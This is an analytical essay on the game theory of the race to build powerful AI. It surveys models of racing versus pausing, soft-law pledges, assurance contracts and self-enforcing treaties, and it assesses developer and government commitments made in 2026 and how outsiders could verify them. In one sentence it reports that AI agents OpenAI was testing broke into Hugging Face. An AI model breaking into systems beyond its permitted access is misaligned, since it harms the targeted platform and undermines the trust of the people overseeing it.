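Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses its level of care once, on a scale from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus care wins. The chance that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of care.

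Suppose losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1. If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, two teams each choose a care level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If all abilities are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead allows, or the second team could overtake it by taking less care. The average lead between two teams is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. With five teams, the chance is 80 percent when abilities are unknown and 83 percent when they are public. More teams make the race more dangerous because each has less chance of winning and the top two are usually closer together.

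In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (June 2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn model firms that split scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

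They also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain by reaching AGI and above which firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. For example, suppose AGI has a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm 10, and otherwise earns the winner 10 and the losers nothing. Winning is then worth −2 on average and losing −6, so each firm would prefer that nobody reached AGI but would rather win than let another firm win.

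Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues say that mergers, resource limits, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public developer could each improve welfare in some environments. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes doom more or less likely depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size.

### Three games in one race

The race may no longer be a prisoner's dilemma if the harm from a disaster would outweigh the benefit of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, study this possibility for two states that could build superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant work. Each state either races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its work safe.

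In a simplified version, the two states are equally likely to win if both race or both pause. If only one races, it wins 80 percent of the time. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state. The table gives one state's average payoff.

| C | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
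| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.28 | −0.18 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −1.00 | −1.08 | Pausing is dominant |

The race is a prisoner's dilemma only when C is below 1.5. Between 1.5 and 7.5 it is a stag hunt, so a mutual pause is stable if each state trusts the other to keep it. Above 7.5, a state does better by pausing even if its rival races, because pausing leaves some chance that the safer state wins.

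Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone would probably put C well above 1.5. But governments act on their own estimates, and the thresholds depend heavily on how likely they think a catastrophe is. If a state puts the risk of catastrophe from racing at 3 percent instead of 15, the race remains a prisoner's dilemma until C reaches about 11.5.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that choose between a baseline strategy and a faster one that neglects risks. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

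The full model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also allows one state to be ahead, which adds a fourth case. In this case, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Mutual racing is most likely when the two states are nearly level. A mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner gains a smaller advantage or when there is moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

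Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, because more people see uncontrolled AI as a serious danger. They cite open letters by experts, and polls in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is indirect evidence at best, since a government may weigh the danger differently from poll respondents.

### When a larger disaster deters nobody

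The size of a disaster can also have no effect on a state's choice. Suppose that in the example above a state that pauses alone has no chance of winning. If its rival races, the state gets −0.15C by pausing and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing. Racing is better by 0.425 however large C is, because the state faces the same risk of disaster either way.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy AGI, where the first to deploy gets nearly everything. Because a disaster would hurt both players equally, a greater potential disaster makes deployment worth less but does not make either player wait longer. This widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss. Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not be effective warnings, because the winner would still take everything.

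Tan proposes sharing the prize, so that coming second is less terrible, and making whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm. In the two-player game, the suicide region disappears when this liability reaches the disaster's total harm to both players, which is twice the harm to one. Nobody could collect the money after an extinction, but Tan thinks the threat would still deter developers, since they cannot know in advance that a failure would kill everyone.

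Tan attributes the disagreement with the RAND model to timing. Abraham and colleagues consider countries deciding whether to start racing, while Tan considers a race already under way and assumes the rival will accelerate. But racing is also the best response to a racing rival in a stag hunt. The cancellation therefore shows that one player can't safely quit a race on its own, but not that a pause would fail if both could slow down together.

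### Keeping pace with safety

Developers can change speed many times and watch how their rivals react, but these models give them only a one-off choice. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms adjust their speed at every moment, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A *safety threshold*, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

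The firms face no risk while both are at or below the threshold. When the more capable firm is above it, both face a *hazard*, a chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The hazard may increase with that firm's distance above the threshold. Pausing does not remove the hazard immediately, because existing systems remain dangerous until safety improves enough.

A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does, with α greater than β. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both *pace*, staying exactly level with the threshold, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but they face no risk. Let r be the rate at which they discount the future. For two firms that start level with the threshold and each earn 1 per unit of time, the total expected value is

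1/(r − g(α − β)) for joint pacing, and 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) for joint racing.

Here λ is the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing worth as much as it is under the actual, changing one. Pacing is at least as good as racing when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth that both firms give up by pacing, so pacing is better than racing when the hazard it avoids is greater than this lost growth.

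A second cutoff determines whether racing can last. Suppose a firm is level with the threshold and ahead of a rival that keeps racing. If the leader paces for a while, it gives up growth at rate (1 − g)α, and the rival's progress hurts it equally whether it paces or races. When λ is above (1 − g)α, the leader does better by pacing even though its rival races, so racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium.

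Fudenberg and Koh use α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5 in one example, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Value of joint racing | Value of joint pacing | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Only pacing |

These regions apply to strategies that depend only on the firms' current capabilities and the threshold. If firms also respond to past behaviour, they can sometimes do better by taking turns to race than by pacing.

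In the middle region, the firms face something close to a stag hunt. Both prefer mutual pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one case with a hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 per unit of its current profit by racing, but only 0.340 by pacing until its rival catches up and then racing again.

The middle region is (1 − g)β wide, so it is larger when one firm's progress hurts the other more. Stronger rivalry leaves the second cutoff unchanged but lowers the first, because racing adds less to the firms' profits when each one's progress cancels more of the other's. In this model, fierce competition can therefore make both pacing and racing possible where racing would otherwise be the only outcome.

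Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, to 0.1 and 0.2 when g is 0.9. But if the firms are already far above the threshold, safety takes so long to catch up that they prefer to keep racing, so an agreement to pace can come too late. This is true even under a strategy that would have them pace from a safer start.

The firms in this model care only about their own profits. If they also cared about society's losses, pacing would be easier to sustain. We would need to measure the hazard of actual AI development to know which region developers are in, and Fudenberg and Koh do not estimate it.

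### What hidden progress changes

AI firms often use systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by adding a fixed delay before a firm's progress becomes visible and affects profits and risk. During the delay, a firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival cannot undo. Joint racing is an equilibrium for any delay. Pacing is never an equilibrium below the first cutoff, and between the cutoffs it lasts only if the delay is short enough.

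If the hazard is constant above the threshold, the longest delay under which pacing can continue in the example above is 0.09 units of time for a hazard of 0.6, 0.35 for 0.8, and 0.61 for 0.9. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can continue whatever the delay, because a firm would not want to race even if nobody noticed.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for example by letting outside evaluators track it. Armstrong and his colleagues found instead that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so a leader can use information about its rivals only to work out how little care it needs to take. In Fudenberg and Koh's newer model, firms can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages rivals from doing so. Information about capabilities is therefore most useful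 when firms have time to act on it.

### How much speed racing adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of racing. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. It uses 5 percent for safety research, which makes later systems less dangerous, and the rest for serving customers.

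| Case | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

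Gan explains the gap by asking how much a further month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept the delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points justifies the wait. A racing lab counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs three times that reduction, or 0.75 points. It also fears losing the commercial prize to a rival, which adds another 7.5 points to the reduction it requires.

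The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also adjusted how strongly the prize rewards speed until racing labs chose the assumed 50 percent share. The calculation therefore estimates how much a common rule would slow labs if they raced this fast, but it doesn't show that they will. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25 percent instead, the common rule would cut it to about 4 percent. For takeoff periods shorter than about 13 months, no prize can reproduce the assumed behaviour.

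A single lab following the common rule achieves only part of the rule's benefit. If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the rule would bring if it applied to every lab. Requiring more safety research also has a limited effect. If every lab spends 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the labs respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

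Gan finds that labs would voluntarily slow to the pace set by the common rule if each published every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would take into account the whole hazard that its research adds. But even a short delay in publishing gives a lab a head start, and rivals abroad would get the findings too.

A voluntary pledge to slow down would fail in this model because each lab chooses one constant research share and cannot react if another lab breaks the pledge. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, so pacing can last without a binding rule.

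### Where competition improves safety

Competition does not always work against safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies an AI provider that sells language model access to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use the model for customer service. A firm loses money if its chatbot gives bad legal advice or insults a customer. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra training to make such accidents rarer.

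A firm with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each firm generally invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. By Tsoy's formulas, two firms each invest about 15 percent more than that level, and five firms each invest about 53 percent more. These figures assume that the firms' products are moderate substitutes, that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and that the provider does little safety training itself.

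More competition can still reduce total safety. In the same example, each firm invests about 17 percent less when there are five firms than when there are two, because it sells less and so gains less from lower costs. The provider may also invest too little, since its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms.

Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, which explains most of its difference from the other models. A travel agency bears the losses from its own chatbot's mistakes, so safety gives it an advantage over its rivals. A firm gains no such advantage by avoiding causing a disaster that would hurt everyone equally. Competition could therefore make chatbots more polite and accurate while making the race to AGI more dangerous.

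### Which assumptions fit

Models of catastrophic risk differ mainly in what happens when one developer slows down. In Tan's model, restraint is pointless because rivals keep racing and the danger stays the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can see the restraint and respond to it, which allows it to last. Fudenberg and Koh's model fits much of the present race better, because leading AI firms release new systems often and study one another's closely.

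A repeated-game model may fit the end of an AI race less well. If some final step gives the winner an irreversible lead, rivals can't punish whoever takes it. If the firms also know when that step is coming, cooperation can break down in earlier stages too, as it does in a repeated game with a known last round. Sharing the prize could then matter more than promising to retaliate.

The AI race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if developers cannot respond to one another, or if they see the shared danger as small compared with what they gain by racing. The second condition depends partly on belief. Two governments in the same situation can be in a prisoner's dilemma if they think the risk is 3 percent and in a stag hunt if they think it is 15 percent.

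### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs, and each chose "Safe" or "Unsafe" development in every round. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more per round, 2.4 instead of 1 against a safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

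The player who was ahead at the end won 100, and players who tied split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything, including the earnings from each round. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no setback and kept the earnings from each round.

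The incentives are easiest to see in a race of nine rounds, the average length. The table gives a player's expected earnings against a rival who always plays Safe.

| Player's choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | 109 | 49 | 12 |

A single unsafe choice wins the race against such a rival, and even at the highest setting it carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback. The first unsafe choice is therefore almost as tempting at the 90 percent setting as at the 10 percent setting. At the 10 percent setting there is hardly a dilemma, because two players expect 61 each if both always play Unsafe and 59 each if both always play Safe.

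Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants in every group often played Unsafe. The low risk of the first step may help explain why the higher maximum made so little difference.

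The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on. The clearest pattern was that people followed their rivals. In the fullest models, the odds that someone played Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after the rival had done so. People who played Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, being ahead was estimated to raise those odds slightly. These patterns came from an exploratory search and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

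Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure instead of focusing only on individual risk. Their experiment can't test that advice directly, because all participants competed under the same rules and none developed alone. Participants' responses to rivals resemble the conditional cooperation seen in public goods games, so visible restraint by one developer might encourage restraint in others.

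### The same race with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues repeated the race with LLM agents, testing seven models in races with two to five players. Before interpreting the models' choices, they used 41 questions about the rules, the payoffs and the state of the race to check whether the models understood the game.

Models that recalled the rules well could still lose track of the race or miscalculate expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic sometimes changed their later choices, as did changing the required answer format under the same rules. Switching between Safe and Unsafe for such reasons does not show a stable attitude to risk.

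Some models played Unsafe about equally often overall but responded differently to the risk level, to a rival's last move or to being behind, so Pham and colleagues compared whole sequences of choices. They describe the models' policies as more extreme than the varied behaviour of people, and treat their findings as exploratory and limited to the models and instructions they tested.

Adding players had no consistent effect either. Any effect is hard to interpret because the payoffs also change with group size. If everyone plays Safe, each player earns 1 per round in a pair but loses 0.2 per round in a group of five. If everyone plays Unsafe, each earns 2 per round in a pair and 0.8 in a group of five. A model that plays Unsafe more often in a larger group could be reacting to its rivals, to these payoffs or to its smaller chance of winning the prize.

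## Pledges and agreements among AI developers and states

Many attempts to bind AI developers to common principles carry no penalty for violations. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) cites a survey that found 84 sets of ethical principles for AI, 88 percent of them released since 2016. Such documents are *soft law*, meaning rules that no court will enforce. The paper also cites a study that found ethical codes have almost no effect on what technology professionals do. Following a code takes time and money and may mean turning down profitable work, so each developer has a reason to leave it to others.

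LaCroix and Mohseni model 100 researchers divided into groups of equal size, such as laboratories. Each researcher can give up part of what they own to follow a guideline. Everyone in a group may suffer a loss unless enough of its members follow the guideline. Researchers compare results and tend to copy those who did better.

One member's choice to follow the guideline changes the outcome only when the group would otherwise fall one member short. The table shows how often that can happen if at least half the group must follow the guideline, members decide independently with equal probability, and each member loses on average half of what they own when the group fails.

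| Group size | Highest chance that one member makes the difference | Highest cost at which following can pay, as a share of what the member owns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 44% | 22% |
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 20 | 18% | 9% |

In the simulations for *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, cooperation spread more easily in small groups. It also spread more easily when following the guideline was less burdensome, when success required fewer followers, and when researchers considered failure more dangerous. LaCroix and Mohseni therefore suggest winning over individual laboratories and professional organisations before trying to establish a universal code. They also warn against long lists of principles. For example, a developer that has an 80 percent chance of accepting each of five principles, independently of the others, has only a 33 percent chance of accepting all five.

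The advice on small groups depends on the model's assumption that a group that fails harms only itself, which is often false for AI. If one careless laboratory could harm everyone, the whole industry has to cooperate. LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that everyone who promises to comply does so, which leaves out the main weakness of soft law.

### Contracts that need enough signatures

An *assurance contract* commits its signers only if enough parties sign. One example is the pledge described at the start, which takes effect once all ten parties have signed. The table compares that pledge with a contract that needs only eight signatures, on the assumption that nobody complies unless the contract takes effect and that somebody then enforces it.

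| Others who sign | Ten needed: party signs | Ten needed: party refuses | Eight needed: party signs | Eight needed: party refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 | 8 |
| 9 | 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 9 |

When the contract needs all ten parties to sign, signing is *weakly dominant*, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. But a single refusal keeps the contract from taking effect. If each party independently signs with a probability of 90 percent, all ten sign only 35 percent of the time, while at least eight sign 93 percent of the time.

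The lower requirement brings back free riding. Once eight parties have signed, each signer gets 3.5 and each of the other two gets 8. Every party would like to be one of the two that don't sign, but if three hold out, the contract fails.

The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a remedy for contracts that fail because everybody expects them to. An outsider promises to pay the signers if too few parties sign. Suppose the outsider promises 1 to each signer of the contract that needs ten signers. A party that signs earns 1 if somebody else refuses and 5.5 if nobody does, and a party that refuses earns 0, so all ten sign and the outsider pays nothing.

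A contract that every party must sign has another weakness. If one of the ten parties refuses, the other nine could still comply and get 4.5 each, while the one that refused would get 9. A party that expects the others to comply anyway therefore has a good reason not to sign.

### Treaties that enforce themselves

No court can force countries to join a treaty or stay in it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many would join anyway. He assumed that members act in their joint interest and that each outsider acts in its own. A treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

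In the ten-party example, the members gain as a group from complying only if there are at least five of them, because each time a member complies, it loses 4.5 and every member, including itself, gains 1.

| Members | Do they comply? | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Yes | 0.5 | 5 |
| 6 | Yes | 1.5 | 6 |
| 10 | Yes | 5.5 | – |

A treaty of five is stable. If one member leaves, the other four stop complying, and the one that left gets 0 instead of 0.5. An outsider that joined would get 1.5 instead of 5. But a member of a treaty of six gets 5 instead of 1.5 by leaving, because the other five keep complying. Larger treaties lose members in the same way until five remain, and the group then gets half of what it would get if everyone complied.

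The members of a ten-party treaty could threaten to stop complying altogether if anyone left. But the nine remaining members would each lose 4.5 if they carried out this threat, so nobody has much reason to believe it. Grim trigger has the same weakness if the parties can renegotiate after a defection.

Barrett's most discouraging result is that stable treaties tend to be small when there is a lot to gain from cooperating. The next table varies how much each party gains from each act of compliance and keeps the cost at 4.5.

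| Benefit to each party | Stable number of members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total gain the group misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 8 | 0.3 | 4.8 | 3 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 | 108.5 |

When each act is worth more, a smaller group of members has enough reason to keep complying, so more parties can safely stay out.

### Trade as a reason to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did far better, and every member state of the United Nations has joined it. Barrett gives much of the credit to a rule that bans members from trading these chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The treaty also worked like an assurance contract, because it could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

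The ten-party example shows why the two provisions belong together. Suppose each pair of parties trades, each side gains 1 from the trade, and treaty members refuse to trade with outsiders. The payoffs below subtract the gains from any trade a party loses.

| Others in the treaty | Party's payoff if it joins | Party's payoff if it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.5 | 0 |
| 6 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 0 |
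| 9 | 5.5 | 0 |

A party gains from joining only if at least seven others join, because a small treaty cuts its members off from most of their trade. If the treaty takes effect only once eight parties have signed, no party can lose by signing early. Once it takes effect, the remaining outsiders gain by joining too.

Members also have to be willing to keep the ban in place. Members of the ozone treaty had an interest in keeping it, because factories could otherwise have moved to countries outside the treaty. The treaty was also an easier case than most, since the United States expected to gain from cutting these chemicals even if it acted alone.

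An AI agreement could similarly reserve advanced chips, cloud computing or access to large markets for developers that comply. By contrast, export controls that stay in place whatever China does may slow Chinese developers, but they give China no reason to join an agreement.

### The commitments of 2026

By early December 2026, AI developers and governments had made several kinds of commitment, none as strong as the ozone treaty. The table also includes a proposed federal law for comparison.

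| Commitment | Whom it binds | Condition | Who can check | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause policy, revised in February | Anthropic | A significant lead over competitors | Mainly Anthropic | Reputation |
| Anthropic's delays, announced in November | Anthropic | Anthropic judges when it is ready | Anthropic, and partly the evaluators it admits | Reputation, and legal risk if it misleads investors |
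| White House accord | Six companies | None | Auditors the companies hire, and their boards | No penalty |
| California and New York laws | Large developers | Size of the developer and its models | State authorities | Fines |
| Proposed federal law | US frontier developers | Congress has to pass it | Government, licensed testers and evaluators inside companies | Government could block training or release |
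| US–China hotline and talks | No developer | None announced | Each government | None announced |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would want this exception, because pausing alone would put it at a disadvantage. But the exception applies when rivals are close, which is also when Roussel and colleagues expect mutual racing to be most likely.

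Another Anthropic pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, which makes it an assurance contract that requires everyone to take part. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic would never have to keep such a pledge, because at least one rival would refuse. A pledge that named a smaller group of leading companies would be harder to dismiss, but the companies left out could free ride.

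In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries to coordinate on limits, and the United States to seek coordination with China. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that his rivals' replies did not endorse the whole plan. xAI's Elon Musk wrote only "Dario is right," while OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators the access Amodei proposed.

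By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders had also proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, under which developers would prove their safeguards before each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by Britain's prime minister for a global pact to keep humans in control. But *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) links to an open letter from employees of frontier developers, but employees cannot commit their companies.

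These statements do not show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because an endorsement does not reveal whether a company would still hold back once it was sure its rivals would.

### What one company will do alone

Anthropic slowed down somewhat without waiting for the others. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

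Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. We would expect a gap like this in a social dilemma. In the ten-party example, a party gains by complying alone only if complying costs it less than 1, but it gains from a rule that binds everyone if complying costs it less than 10.

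*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" through which one company's restraint might spread. People choose to work at Anthropic because of some responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down why, which pushes those companies to adopt it. Adopting the practice then brings a selective incentive. In the ten-party example, complying would become a party's dominant strategy if a good reputation among recruits and customers were worth more than 3.5 to it.

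This strategy can work for practices that recruits can see and that a company can adopt without falling behind in the race. Amodei concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one toward superintelligence and one toward safety standards he considers far too low.

Restraint may also cost less than it seems. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, though this is weak evidence about the delay's effect. Tech Trenches points out that a major index was adding the shares that day, which forced funds that track the index to buy them.

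### The accord, the laws and the talks

OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for four layers of oversight at each company: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties, does not limit speed and does not require companies to publish audit results.

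The accord has only six signatories, so it avoids the difficulty that Mailath and Postlewaite found in getting large groups to agree. But it leaves each signatory free to race. In Gan's model, labs would respond to more productive safety research by racing faster, which would cancel 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

The accord has become more specific since September. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold the first meeting of each board committee by then. The deadlines make delays easier to spot, but a company that misses one still risks only its reputation.

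State laws bind even companies that would rather not take part. Large developers in California and New York must test their models, publish summaries of the results and explain how they assess catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would add regular risk reports and independent evaluators. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares, and a company that large might treat such a fine as a price, as the parents in Haifa seem to have done.

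The federal law that Amodei proposes would penalise violators much more heavily. Developers would have to assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models, and the government could block the training or release of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its capabilities. This would bring the incentives closer to those of an enforced contract, because a developer could no longer gain by defecting if the government caught it in time.

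Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their negligence. Mowshowitz agrees, and adds that liability alone would not give companies the right incentives. A company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, so lawsuits deter it least from causing the worst disasters.

There is so far less to enforce between the United States and China. In September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Neither step requires a developer to slow down, but talks could still build the trust that two countries in a stag hunt need to cooperate.

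The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* criticises Amodei's September essay for relying on chip controls. It applies the model of Roussel and colleagues to a leader that pauses while the state behind it keeps racing. In that model, the state behind stops racing when it sees a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents could therefore do more for an agreement than tighter controls, if the other side believes the evidence.

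### Can outsiders check?

Countries have often limited only what they could observe. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, where they were much harder to detect from a distance. Amodei suggested the SALT agreements, which capped US and Soviet missiles, as a model for limiting how fast AI improves itself. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles but can't measure a rate of improvement. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions.

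Anthropic's delay illustrates the problem. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see the run begin. There is still some independent reason to believe in a delay. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed in October, that it was postponing the training of a new model by more than a month, and a false statement there could have legal consequences.

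An evaluator inside a company can check much more. For example, it could verify a waiting period by comparing the date a model finished training with records of when researchers began using it. But Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety work, so the evaluator would also have to decide whether a tool that finds a model's mistakes serves safety or makes the next model more capable.

Inside access may even let outsiders estimate the pace of progress. WPXI reports that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such a rough estimate could reveal a large acceleration but probably not a small breach of a speed limit. It is still useful if, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies hold back only when they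 can see what their rivals are doing.

The evaluators need a reason to report what they find. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A firm that might lose such a contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fee on all developers.

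### A pact or a cartel?

Amodei asked for an exemption from antitrust law so that developers could agree on limits. Critics see this as a request to form a cartel. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning it would let large companies use regulation against smaller ones. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed cost of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot. For example, audits that cost $20 million a year would take 0.2 percent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, but all of it at a company with $20 million.

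In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks whether the industry should regulate itself. A rule that slows everyone equally preserves the leader's advantage, and Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one.

Game theory does not settle whether these critics are right, because an agreement to slow down and an agreement to keep prices high can have the same payoffs for the companies that sign. The two agreements differ in how they affect everyone else. High prices hurt customers. A slower pace also hurts them by delaying useful products, but it benefits them if it prevents a disaster. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how dangerous the technology is, and the companies have reasons to exaggerate or play down the danger.

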